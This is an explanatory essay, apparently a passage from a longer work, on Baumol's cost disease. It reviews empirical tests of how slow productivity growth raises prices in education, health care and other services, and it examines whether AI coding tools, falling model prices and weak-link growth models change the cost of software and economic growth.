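If the cost disease is real, prices should rise faster in industries whose productivity grows slowly. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, tested this in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008) with data on 67 American industries from 1948 to 2001. Earlier studies had mostly relied on descriptive statistics, according to Hartwig, who applied the same test to Swiss data. Nordhaus used regressions, which estimate how much one quantity changes when another does, and repeated them for several periods and measures of productivity.

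Prices behaved almost exactly as Baumol had predicted. The coefficient on productivity was close to minus one, so if one industry's productivity grew 1 percentage point a year faster than another's, its prices grew about 1 point a year more slowly. Real output also grew more slowly in slow-improving industries than in others, so buyers did shift toward what was becoming cheaper. Jobs followed the prediction less closely. Hours of work grew more slowly in fast-improving industries, but only outside manufacturing. Within manufacturing, lower prices may have attracted enough new buyers to keep the workers busy.

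In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019), Helland and Tabarrok ran a similar test using data from 1987 to 2016 on 139 industries, including many more services. Prices again rose most where productivity grew least. Computer makers had large productivity gains and falling prices, while drug makers' measured productivity fell and their prices rose.

The shift toward industries with slow productivity growth also slowed growth in the economy as a whole. Nordhaus estimated that it lowered annual growth by 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points, depending on the method. Duernecker and colleagues found a smaller loss of 0.24 points. They attribute the difference partly to the years after 2001, when the effect was weak, and partly to a different method of calculation.

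### Who receives the gains

When a company learns to make a product with less labor, the saving can go to its customers, its workers or its owners. Nordhaus found that nearly all of it went to customers. Pay and profits in an industry depended very little on that industry's own productivity growth.

The price coefficient already implies this. Suppose output per hour grows by 3 percent a year in lamp making and by 1 percent in the average industry. If lamp prices rise 2 points a year more slowly than other prices, revenue per hour of work grows at the same rate in lamp making as elsewhere. The lamp company then has no extra revenue to share with its workers, who benefit from cheaper lamps only by buying them, as everyone else does.

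This fits Baumol's assumption that pay moves together across industries, but it fits less well with his idea that organized labor in the progressive sector wins a share of the gains first. The regressions compare industries with one another, so they cannot show how fast pay rises in all of them at once.

Chicago Booth Review's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease* shows that economists can agree about prices and still disagree about the theory. In a poll on the cost disease, Pete Klenow of Stanford strongly agreed with the theory because productivity and price trends are so clearly opposed across industries. Nordhaus disagreed, writing that the effect "could go either way depending upon labor demand." His own data establish that industries with slow productivity growth become relatively expensive, but not that a boom in one industry will raise pay in another.

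### Measuring what a service produces

Statisticians usually calculate an industry's real output by dividing its sales by a price index. If they miss an improvement in quality, they overstate price growth and understate output growth by the same amount. The industry then appears to have slow productivity growth and fast price growth, which pushes Nordhaus's coefficient toward minus one even if there is no cost disease.

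The result is more reliable in manufacturing, where output is easier to count, and Helland and Tabarrok report that Nordhaus found the relationship in 28 manufacturing industries. Between 1950 and 2010, labor productivity in manufacturing grew sixfold relative to productivity in health, education and government services. For measurement error to explain that gap, productivity in those services would have had to grow by about 3 percent a year for 60 years without any of the growth appearing in the statistics.

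That is conceivable for parts of medicine. David Cutler, a Harvard health economist, told Chicago Booth Review that he was uncertain about the cost disease because health care "has a lot of tech change." It is much harder to believe of schools, since the math scores of American 17-year-olds fluctuated by only about 3 percent between 1978 and 2012.

Some official figures are wrong. Duernecker and colleagues found that measured productivity in restaurants and bars had fallen by half a percent a year since the 1940s. They suggest that expensive restaurants, which need more staff, may have gradually replaced cheaper ones. If statisticians count the extra waiters but miss the better meals, productivity appears to fall.

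Two Brookings Institution economists, Triplett and Bosworth (2003), wrote in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries* that "Baumol's Disease has been cured." They found that output per worker in 27 service industries grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, almost the same as in the whole economy. Among the 22 industries with longer records, the average had been only 1 percent a year from 1977 to 1995. Most of the acceleration came from producing more with the same inputs. Computers contributed less to it because service companies had already been benefiting from them before 1995.

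Five years is a short period from which to conclude that the cost disease has been cured, and these were boom years. Leaving out one industry, stockbroking, lowers the average acceleration in the 22 industries from 1.4 percentage points to 0.8. The average also hides large differences, as the longer record compiled by Duernecker and colleagues shows.

| Service industry | Average growth of labor productivity since the late 1940s, percent a year |
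|---|---|
| Broadcasting and telecommunications | 4.74 |
| Wholesale trade | 2.84 |
| Retail trade | 2.12 |
| Performing arts, spectator sports and museums | 1.46 |
| Computer systems design | 0.83 |
| Doctors' offices and other outpatient care | 0.69 |
| Education | 0.65 |
| Hospitals, nursing homes and residential care | 0.11 |

Productivity in services with above-average growth rose by 2.35 percent a year as a group, compared with 2.05 percent for goods and 0.33 percent for the other services. The faster group includes shops, which Baumol had placed among the activities that could not keep improving, while companies that design computer systems are in the slower one. Telephone companies and wholesalers may have escaped the cost disease, but hospitals did not. Of the 37 industries, 15 changed groups between the first and second halves of the period, 11 of them from fast to slow.

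Alwyn Young of the London School of Economics raised a more fundamental objection about the workers. Suppose the people already in teaching are the most gifted at it. As schools expand, they have to hire less gifted people, and the average ability of teachers falls. Factories, meanwhile, shrink and keep their best workers. Measured productivity will then grow faster in factories than in schools even if methods improve equally in both.

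Young (2014) tested this in *Structural transformation, the mismeasurement of productivity growth, and the cost disease* using changes in military spending, which move workers between industries for reasons unrelated to their productivity. He found that the average worker's effectiveness did fall as an industry's share of employment grew. The estimate was imprecise, and he concluded only that equal productivity growth in goods and services was plausible.

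Later evidence has weakened Young's case. In *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services*, Shu compared the pay of Americans who left manufacturing with that of people already working in services. Those who went into education, health and public services earned less than their new colleagues, as Young's theory suggests, but those who went into professional services earned more. In Shu's model, the sorting of workers contributes little to the cost disease overall.

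Even if Young were right, the higher price of schooling would be real, because a school that has to hire less effective teachers still pays more for the same amount of teaching. The cause would be the expansion of schooling rather than slow progress in teaching methods.

### Schools, colleges and hospitals since 1950

*Revisiting Baumol's Disease* reports that about a quarter of workers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, work in education, health and government services. Americans complain most about the prices of education and health care. Helland and Tabarrok charted American prices from 1950 to 2016, adjusted for general inflation.

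| Item | Real price in 2016 (1950 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Higher education | 586 |
| Elementary and secondary education | 534 |
| Health care | more than 300 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 175 |
| All consumer services | 157 |
| All consumer goods | 53 |
| New vehicles | about 50 |
| Home appliances | about 14 |

They argue that the Baumol effect best explains most of this pattern. The sixfold productivity gap between manufacturing and the health, education and government sector roughly matches the rise in the price of health care relative to goods. But education became 10 or 11 times as expensive relative to goods, so something else must have added a further 70 or 80 percent. Pay may have risen faster in education than elsewhere, or schools may have used more staff for each student.

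According to Helland and Tabarrok's figures, public spending per school student, after inflation, rose from $2,311 in 1950 to $12,673 in 2013, or about 5.5 times. Spending on instruction per teacher, nine-tenths of which is salary and benefits, rose 2.6 times, and the number of teachers per student roughly doubled. Multiplied together, these two changes account for almost the whole increase, with higher spending per teacher making up somewhat more than half of it. Only the rise in spending per teacher can be the cost disease, because the rest came from a decision to have smaller classes.

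What students pay for college depends on public funding as well as on the college's costs. At public colleges, the share of costs that students paid rose from about 50 percent to nearly 75 percent between 2000 and 2015. If the share had stayed at 50 percent, the average student would have paid about a third less in 2015. That part of the increase came from shifting costs from taxpayers to families and had nothing to do with productivity.

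In health care, spending per person rose almost ninefold after inflation, from $1,185 in 1960 to $10,363 in 2016. Helland and Tabarrok estimate that physicians' real income tripled over the same period while the number of physicians per person doubled. Nurses' pay and numbers rose about as much. Spending per person on doctors and nurses therefore rose about sixfold, and a large part of the increase came from hiring more of them. If all pay in health care had tripled, higher pay would explain about half of the growth in spending per person.

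### Whose pay rose

The cost disease raises prices by raising pay, and Helland and Tabarrok met the sharpest criticism on this point. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, reviewed their book in June 2019 and found the argument fairly convincing, but he could not find the pay increases it required. Official figures showed teachers' salaries only 6 percent higher than in 1970 after inflation, while the cost per pupil had more than doubled. He also noted that doctors' salaries make up only about a fifth of health spending.

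Tabarrok replied on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that so much else happens over such long periods that the evidence would never be conclusive. He compared the Baumol effect to global warming, in which "the tides come and go but the sea level is slowly rising." Alexander was disappointed with this answer, and reasonably so, because he had objected that the main cause in the theory was missing, not that the data were noisy.

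A week after the review, Slate Star Codex's *Followup On The Baumol Effect* pressed the point harder. It questioned how wage growth could be forcing schools to pay more when the typical worker's real pay had barely grown, even in manufacturing. College graduates had done better, with their pay rising by perhaps 50 to 100 percent, but education and medicine had become 200 to 300 percent more expensive. One source suggested that doctors' pay had risen by about 60 percent between 1960 and 2005, almost all of it before 1975.

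Part of the disagreement comes from different starting dates. Helland and Tabarrok begin in 1950, and they report that spending per teacher grew by far the fastest between 1950 and 1970. Alexander's salary figures begin in 1970, after most of that growth was over. Helland and Tabarrok's measure also includes benefits, which have grown faster than salaries. The cost disease therefore explains the rising cost of schools in the 1950s and 1960s well, but it explains the increases since then less well.

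Another part comes from what the price is compared with. Consumer goods cost about half as much in 2016 as in 1950 after general inflation, so a worker whose real wage had not changed could buy nearly twice as many goods. A music lesson from that worker would cost nearly twice as much relative to those goods. Services can therefore become more expensive relative to goods even when pay is flat. Alexander was right, however, that flat pay cannot explain a fivefold rise in the cost of a lesson after general inflation, unless the lesson also takes more labor.

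Pay rose unevenly in Helland and Tabarrok's data. Barbers and bus drivers have had essentially no increase in real income since 1960, although average income rose by about half. Lawyers, dentists, pharmacists and veterinarians roughly doubled their incomes. Barbering is the textbook case of a job with little productivity growth, and Baumol's theory predicts that pay in such jobs will rise with pay elsewhere, but barbers' pay hardly did.

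The two economists therefore attribute the price increases mainly to the rising cost of skilled labor. They sorted their 139 industries by productivity growth and by the share of workers with a college education. Prices rose most in industries that were in the lowest quarter for productivity growth and the highest quarter for the share of graduates. Industries with fast productivity growth had small price increases even if they employed many graduates, because their productivity gains offset the higher salaries.

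Baumol assumed a single wage for everyone, which rose with productivity in the progressive sector. In Helland and Tabarrok's version, hospitals and colleges pay more because skilled people have become scarce relative to the demand for them throughout the economy. They conclude that training more programmers, chemical engineers and statisticians would make medical care cheaper, since hospitals recruit from the same pool of able graduates. A fall in the demand for programmers should also make it cheaper.

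Alexander withdrew another of his objections. He had pointed out that the average man had to work five months to pay for a year at a private college in 1971 and fourteen months in 2016. The cost disease should not cause such a change if everyone's pay keeps up. He later accepted that college can become less affordable for people whose pay has lagged behind. The figures also exaggerate the change if they use advertised tuition, because colleges have raised advertised prices while giving larger discounts to poorer students.

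### Subsidies, administrators and better care

Several other explanations compete with the cost disease, and more than one may be true. They lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Cost disease | Pay keeps up with similar occupations, and prices rise under very different rules and in many countries |
| Subsidies with restricted supply | Pay or profits pull ahead of similar occupations, and prices rise less where customers pay for themselves |
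| Growing administration | Administrators take a rising share of spending |
| More staff | Teachers per pupil or nurses per patient increase |
| Better quality | Results improve as spending rises |

The evidence that administrators drove up the cost of education is weaker than many people assume. Administration accounted for 15.7 to 17 percent of public colleges' spending each year from 1980 to 2014, with no upward trend. The share spent on running and maintaining buildings fell from 9 to 7 percent, which is evidence against the idea that amenities such as climbing walls and swimming pools drove up tuition. Public schools have only about 0.4 principals and administrators for every 100 students.

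Alexander objected that if administration keeps a constant share of a budget that doubles, spending on administration doubles too. The share going to teachers' pay has also stayed roughly constant or fallen, and he found that salaries and benefits together made up a smaller part of school spending in 2016 than in 1990. A constant share shows that administration did not grow faster than the rest of the budget, but it does not show that teachers' pay drove up spending and administration followed.

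American health care has unusually high administrative costs. A doctor's office employs 2.2 administrative workers per physician, about twice as many as in Canada. This helps explain why American care is more expensive than Canadian care, but not why it keeps getting more expensive. If administration had been 10 percent of health spending in 1950 and all other costs had only doubled since then, administration would have to be 82 percent of spending today to account for the rest of the growth.

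The rival explanation for rising costs with the clearest support is an increase in staff per pupil or patient, which is directly visible in the figures. In public schools, the number of staff per 100 students rose from 10 to 12.5 between 1980 and 2007, while real spending per student doubled. The additional staff therefore explain a quarter to a third of the increase in spending. Real spending per staff member rose by about 60 percent.

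Better quality may explain a good deal of the rising cost of medicine, though it explains little of the rise in schools. Americans live longer than they did in 1960, partly because of medical care. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones argue that people who are already well off would rather buy extra years of life than more possessions, so health care should take a growing share of their income. Their model implies that this share could reasonably reach 30 percent or more by 2050. The model explains why people would buy more care, but not why each treatment would become more expensive.

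Oil booms can help test this because they raise local incomes without raising productivity generally. Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo found that health spending in American oil regions rose by a smaller percentage than income did. Helland and Tabarrok also cite three studies which found that income and productivity growth in the progressive sector both mattered, but that productivity growth usually had the stronger effect.

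The most serious rival explanation is subsidies combined with restricted supply, which some critics call "cost disease socialism." Governments help people pay for college and medical care while limiting how many doctors may train and who may open a hospital. Demand rises but supply cannot grow much, so prices go up. Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, proposed that this explained much of the increase. Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, accepted Helland and Tabarrok's facts but argued that government spending had greatly amplified the Baumol effect. In his view, without that spending, schools and hospitals would have hired fewer people and wages there would have risen far less.

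Caplan's argument depends on how hard it is to find more workers. If thousands of graduates would teach for roughly what they could earn elsewhere, extra government money mainly buys more teachers. Helland and Tabarrok think teachers already earn close to that amount because, by most estimates, unions raise their pay by only about 5 percent. If the number of medical graduates is fixed, extra money mainly raises doctors' pay. Alexander doubted that the Baumol effect applied to doctors at all, since medical schools would still attract students if salaries had risen less.

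The evidence Helland and Tabarrok favor most is that Americans bought more education and health care even as prices rose. A simple increase in costs should have made them buy less, so waste or regulation cannot be the only cause. But subsidies could also explain the pattern, because they raise both prices and purchases.

Veterinarians have similar skills to doctors, but most of their customers pay their own bills. Veterinarians' real income has doubled since 1960, about the same increase as for lawyers, so a large rise in pay did not require public money. Doctors' real income tripled on the same figures, as we would expect if subsidies and limits on training had added to a general rise in skilled workers' pay.

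Plastic surgery prices also suggest that subsidies have raised the price of health care. Patients usually pay for plastic surgery themselves, and its price rose by 32 percent over a period in which consumer prices rose by 47 percent, according to another Econlib essay. Surgeons' time should have become more expensive for every kind of operation. But cosmetic procedures may also have become quicker and simpler, in which case the example shows that productivity growth can hold down the price of surgery.

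Hospital prices also suggest that the cost disease explains only part of the increase. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' indexes, they have more than quadrupled since the end of 1996, while overall consumer prices have roughly doubled. The relative price of hospital care has therefore risen more than 2 percent a year. Over the postwar period, hospital productivity grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity in the whole economy. That gap accounts for a little over half of the rise in the relative price, unless it has widened considerably since 1996. Faster growth in the pay of skilled staff, higher markups or more staff per patient would have to explain the rest. For medical care services as a whole, the relative price has risen only about 1.5 percent a year since the early 1980s, which is much closer to what slow productivity growth would produce.

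Other countries provide the best evidence that American policy is not the whole explanation. Kling notes that health spending has been rising at the same rate in most developed countries, despite their different systems. He adds that patients in nearly all of them pay only a small part of the bill directly, so the systems may be less different than they look. In education, costs have risen at similar rates in public schools, which face little competition, and in colleges, which compete for students. Caplan (2019), in *Gratis and Extravagance*, answers that public and private education are both almost always nonprofit, so managers have little reason to cut costs.

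Not every expensive service fits Baumol's theory. Building a subway line in New York or Los Angeles costs 2 to 10 times as much as in cities in other developed countries. Helland and Tabarrok blame labor contracts that require inefficient methods and a legal system that lets many people block a project. Building houses uses many of the same trades, but its real cost has risen by only about 40 percent since 1950.

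## How AI changes the cost of producing software

In *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, a book chapter from the 1980s, Baumol counted writing software as a handicraft, like teaching. He explained that computing combines hardware, which was rapidly becoming cheaper, with software, which programmers still worked out by hand. He thought that labor might be almost impossible to reduce. He cited estimates that programming and other handicraft work rose from perhaps 20 percent of computing budgets at the start of the 1970s to some 80 percent at the end.

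These figures are rough, but they fit the slow productivity growth that Duernecker and colleagues found at companies that design computer systems. Some of that slowness may be because these companies' output is hard to measure.

### Why the slow part takes over the budget

*Unbalanced Growth Revisited* (Baumol, Blackman and Wolff, 1985) calls activities like computing "asymptotically stagnant." One part of such an activity improves quickly and another improves slowly, and over time the slow part comes to make up almost all of the cost.

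Suppose a computing job costs a company $80 for hardware and $20 for programming. The hardware cost halves every two and a half years. The programming always takes the same number of hours, and programmers' pay rises by 2 percent a year.

| Years | Hardware | Programming | Total | Programming's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80.00 | $20.00 | $100.00 | 20% |
| 10 | $5.00 | $24.38 | $29.38 | 83% |
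| 20 | $0.31 | $29.72 | $30.03 | 99% |
| 30 | $0.02 | $36.23 | $36.25 | 99.9% |

The cost of the job falls by 71 percent in the first decade. It reaches its lowest point, about $28, after 13 or 14 years, then starts to rise, and is soon rising almost as fast as programmers' pay. Hardware keeps improving as quickly as before, but it now makes up so little of the cost that further improvement saves almost nothing.

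The example assumes that every job needs the same mix of hardware and programming. But a company can use cheap hardware to save programmers' time, for instance by running a simple program that wastes computing power instead of paying someone to write an efficient one. If companies had been able to do this easily (an elasticity of substitution above one), programming's share of the budget would have fallen. It rose to 80 percent, which suggests that companies could not easily make this substitution in the 1970s.

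Baumol thought slow productivity growth in programming could hold back the whole economy. Information technology raises productivity in other industries, but as their productivity grows faster than programming's, software becomes relatively more expensive. Companies then buy less software than they otherwise would, which slows productivity growth again. AI could break this cycle if it kept raising productivity in programming year after year.

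To judge whether it has, we need to distinguish four amounts: the price of running an AI model, the cost of writing code, the price customers pay for software, and the cost of a whole working system. The last includes deciding what the software should do, reviewing it, securing it and maintaining it.

### The price of running a model

AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) of math, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

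*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025 a model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did equally well for about 0.04 cents a question. None of the paper's five benchmarks tests programming, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given score was falling 5- to 10-fold a year on several kinds of test, including software engineering.

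These figures apply to a buyer who wants a fixed level of performance and always switches to the cheapest model that provides it. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, took the listed prices of all text and code models with enough data and adjusted them for capability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 10 to 59 percent, and the adjusted price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

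| Measure | Annual change |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score in math, science and games | down about 92% |
| Price of a fixed score, including on software engineering tests | down 80–90% |
| Listed price per token, adjusted for capability | down about 40% |
| Listed price per token of the same model over time | down about 7% |
| Average listed price per token of the models on sale | up about 7% |

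The last two rows explain much of the disagreement. AI companies release better models at similar prices and rarely cut the price of existing ones, so a software company that always uses the latest model gets better results but doesn't pay less per token.

The choice of buyer explains only part of the gap. Even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data became only 37 to 57 percent cheaper a year, so differences in the tests and the periods must also contribute. The adjustment for capability is also uncertain, because six of the benchmarks it uses may have leaked into the models' training data. Without those six, the adjusted price falls by only about 30 percent a year.

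A lower price per token does not necessarily make a completed task cheaper, because a model that reasons for longer uses more tokens. Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task had fallen.

The prices businesses actually pay for AI models have moved in both directions. Vercel, a software company that routes traffic to AI models, reports in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) that the average price per token on that traffic rose almost 20 percent in May 2026, held steady in June and fell 13.6 percent in July. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, by the expense-management company Ramp, reports a larger drop in the effective price per million tokens, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 later in the year.

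Total spending can rise while the price per token falls. In Vercel's data, customers spent 37 percent more in July even though each token cost less. *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won't* (Murphy 2026) describes a customer-support software company whose annual AI bill was set to rise from about $400,000 to $1.4 million because it had grown past 150 users and had to move from a plan that included usage to one that charged for every token. Murphy runs an AI translation company, so he both buys and sells AI services.

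### How much faster developers work

A well-known experiment found that AI made software developers slower. METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. Between February and June 2025, they worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, and misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points.

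The trial shows how poorly people can judge their own speed, but its main result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18 percent less time with AI than without it. Tasks done by the 47 new recruits took 4 percent less time with AI. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small slowdown.

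The second experiment probably understates the gains, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably discouraged others. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

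A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), offers some support for this explanation. It estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Even 12 percent is far from the tenfold savings some developers describe. Either the tasks developers held back were very different, or they were again overestimating how much AI helped.

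Surveys produce much higher figures. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

Those figures are probably too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgment, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the value of their work.

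Even an accurate report of speed can overstate the gain in value, because AI changes which tasks people do. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* gives the example of an engineer who spends 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on documentation. If AI doubles the speed of coding but does nothing for documentation, the same work takes 30 hours, so productivity has risen by a third. But the engineer may now choose to spend 30 hours on code and 10 on documentation. Without AI, that week's output would have taken 70 hours, so the gain appears to be 75 percent. Some of the extra code was not worth writing before, so the true gain is between a third and 75 percent.

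Epoch AI studied accepted code changes by 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, whose code is public. It used three AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 2 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2025. The share fell to 0.7 percent the next quarter but reached 8 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

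Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so some of these engineers almost certainly produced far more code with AI. But the three models' estimates often differed by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less software, or built it differently. People who build an AI coding tool are also likely to be among its most skilled users.

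Despite these problems, there is a good case that AI has moved coding into the progressive sector, at least for those who use it heavily. In METR's survey, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, which implies growth of about 54 percent in a year. Even if the true growth rate were a tenth of that, it would be more than six times the long-run productivity growth of companies that design computer systems.

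A progressive activity has to keep improving, though, and one or two years of fast growth could be a one-time jump. The respondents expected growth to slow to about 25 percent over the following year. The gains also had not yet spread far by the middle of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Federal Reserve, found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on productivity in the whole economy appeared small.

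### What customers pay

Software became cheaper for consumers long before AI could write it. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, report that software's official price index fell by an average of 5.3 percent a year over 25 years. They attribute the decline to the switch from disks to downloads, outsourcing to lower-wage countries, and competition from free, ad-funded websites.

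Software could become cheaper to buy even if programmers still wrote it by hand, no faster than before, as long as the number of customers kept growing. Once a program exists, a company can sell another copy at almost no cost, much as an orchestra can sell another copy of a recording.

This long decline ended just as AI was making code cheaper to write. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the index rose about 20 percent, an annual rate of 73 percent. Schwab (2026) reports that prices were 17 percent higher in June 2026 than a year earlier, the largest increase on record. Businesses also paid more. O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, found that publishers of application software raised their prices 8.5 percent in the year to May, the most since that record began in 1998.

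Part of the rise in the consumer index comes from flash drives, which the index covers along with software. They became about 70 percent more expensive because data centers were buying so many memory chips. Axios' *What the rise in flash drives tells us about inflation (and AI)* (2026) treats them as an example of AI investment raising the price of ordinary goods.

Better software may explain another part. If a company adds an AI assistant to a spreadsheet program and raises its price, the index records only the higher price. Barbarino and colleagues tried to correct for this using test scores. Across 117 comparisons, the leading AI models improved by an average of 39 percent between November and March. The table shows how the index changes if some of that improvement carries over to the software people use at home.

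| Adjustment | Change in consumer software prices, November 2025 to March 2026, annual rate |
|---|---|
| None | up 73% |
| Without flash drives and blank disks | up 52% |
| Also assuming that a quarter of the AI improvement carries over | up 22% |
| Assuming that half of it carries over | up 1% |

The result depends almost entirely on a guess about how much users benefit from better AI models. Someone who uses a spreadsheet for a household budget may get little from a model that is better at advanced mathematics. Barbarino and colleagues conclude that measurement problems could account for between a quarter and well over half of software's contribution to inflation, so some of the measured price increase may be real.

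AI itself gives companies a reason to raise prices. A traditional program costs its maker almost nothing when a customer uses it, but with an AI feature the company has to pay for computing power every time. If it charges a fixed monthly fee, its costs rise as customers use the feature more, and it may increase the fee. Cloud computing was also becoming more expensive as AI companies competed for space in data centers.

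So far, cheaper code has not made software cheaper to buy, but it may. A company that spends less on programming has no reason to lower its prices until a competitor threatens to take its customers, and AI makes it easier for new competitors to appear. But programming is only one of the costs the price must cover.

### The next slow part

Suppose a working system costs $100, with $30 for writing the code and $70 for everything else: deciding what it should do, reviewing and testing it, securing it, and fixing it in later years. If AI cuts the cost of writing code by 90 percent, the total falls to $73, and the other work makes up 96 percent of it. Further progress in coding then matters much less than progress in the other work. Making code free would save only $3 more, while halving the cost of the other work would save $35.

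AI can help with much of that other work too. It can write tests, look for security flaws and explain old code to a new programmer. Some developers in METR's second experiment said AI changed the quality of the code and how much testing and documentation they did.

However, cheaper code can also create more work. If developers produce twice as many changes and someone still has to understand each one before it goes into use, the time spent on review doubles. More software in use also means more to maintain. The total cost of review and maintenance could grow even if each review or repair became somewhat quicker.

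How much people still need to check AI's work depends on how reliable it is. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported testing six leading models on tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its general measure of AI capability. The tasks did not directly test programming, but the results suggest that models with strong benchmark scores still need supervision. Murphy similarly argues that a cheap AI draft of a translation is worth little if correcting it costs as much as the draft saved.

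Checking may become faster as the models improve, but deciding what a system should do is more likely to stay slow. A hospital that wants software to plan its nurses' shifts has to settle who may swap with whom, how much notice nurses should get and what happens when someone is ill. AI can draft the rules and build a trial version in an afternoon, which may help people see what they want. But managers and nurses still have to agree on the rules, and someone has to take responsibility if a ward is left without enough staff.

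Computing power could also make up a larger share of the cost of producing software, reversing the pattern that Baumol described. Prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose by a record 26 percent in the year to April 2026, according to O'Trakoun. Chips became more expensive because demand grew faster than factories could supply them, not because of the cost disease, and prices may fall again when more factories open.

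If people still have to spend time agreeing on what to build and vouching for the result, software will remain asymptotically stagnant even though writing code is now fast. Its cost would fall steeply for some years and then rise with those people's pay.

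## How much richer cheap software alone can make an economy

Average pay depends on how much an economy produces in an hour of work and how much of that goes to workers:

average real pay per hour = labor share × real income per hour of work

If workers' share of national income stays the same, average pay can rise only as much as that income does. If cheap software makes a country 2 percent richer, average pay can rise by about 2 percent, or 80 cents an hour for a nurse who earns $40 an hour. Nurses could get more if hospitals were especially short of them, but other workers would then get less.

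### Essential and hard to improve

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest step in two centuries of automation. They start from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which production consists of many tasks. Workers perform a task until someone automates it, and machines perform it from then on. Total output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

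where K is the amount of machinery and other capital, L is the amount of labor, A is the general level of technology and α is the share of tasks that machines perform, weighted by importance. Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas. It implies an elasticity of substitution of one, so each task keeps the same share of spending however cheap it becomes.

If A grows at a rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−α), because a richer economy also builds more machines. With g at 1 percent, automating half of all tasks instead of a third would raise growth from 1.5 to 2 percent a year, and the share of income that goes to the owners of machines from a third to a half. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the internet, as Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. By this formula, growth should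 have sped up over two centuries of automation.

Aghion and colleagues use Baumol's cost disease to explain why the owners of machines can receive well below 100 percent of income even if machines do almost everything. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution below one), automated tasks become so cheap that they take a shrinking share of spending, which offsets the effect of automating more of them. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

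Tasks of this kind are called weak links because production requires them and they limit the gain from improving all the others. The idea goes back to economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

### Seventy years of automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti tried to measure how much weak links have held back growth. In their model, firms use machines or people for each task, whichever costs less. Machines and people both improve over time, but at different speeds.

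Official statistics cover output, pay and capital, but nobody publishes the share of tasks that machines perform. Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool, OpenAI's Deep Research, to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at various dates. By its estimates, machines performed 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

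Combining these estimates with official data, they found that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. They also calculated that if firms had automated nothing new after 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, because the tasks people still did would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

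These historical results depend heavily on the AI tool's estimates. If automation was actually half as fast as the tool estimated, the 3.6-point gap falls to 0.1 points. The software calculation uses only software's share of the economy and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so it doesn't depend on these estimates.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Studies usually find that the elasticity between capital and labor is below one. A review that combined many of them estimated it at 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be even lower, because firms can also replace labor with capital by automating more tasks.

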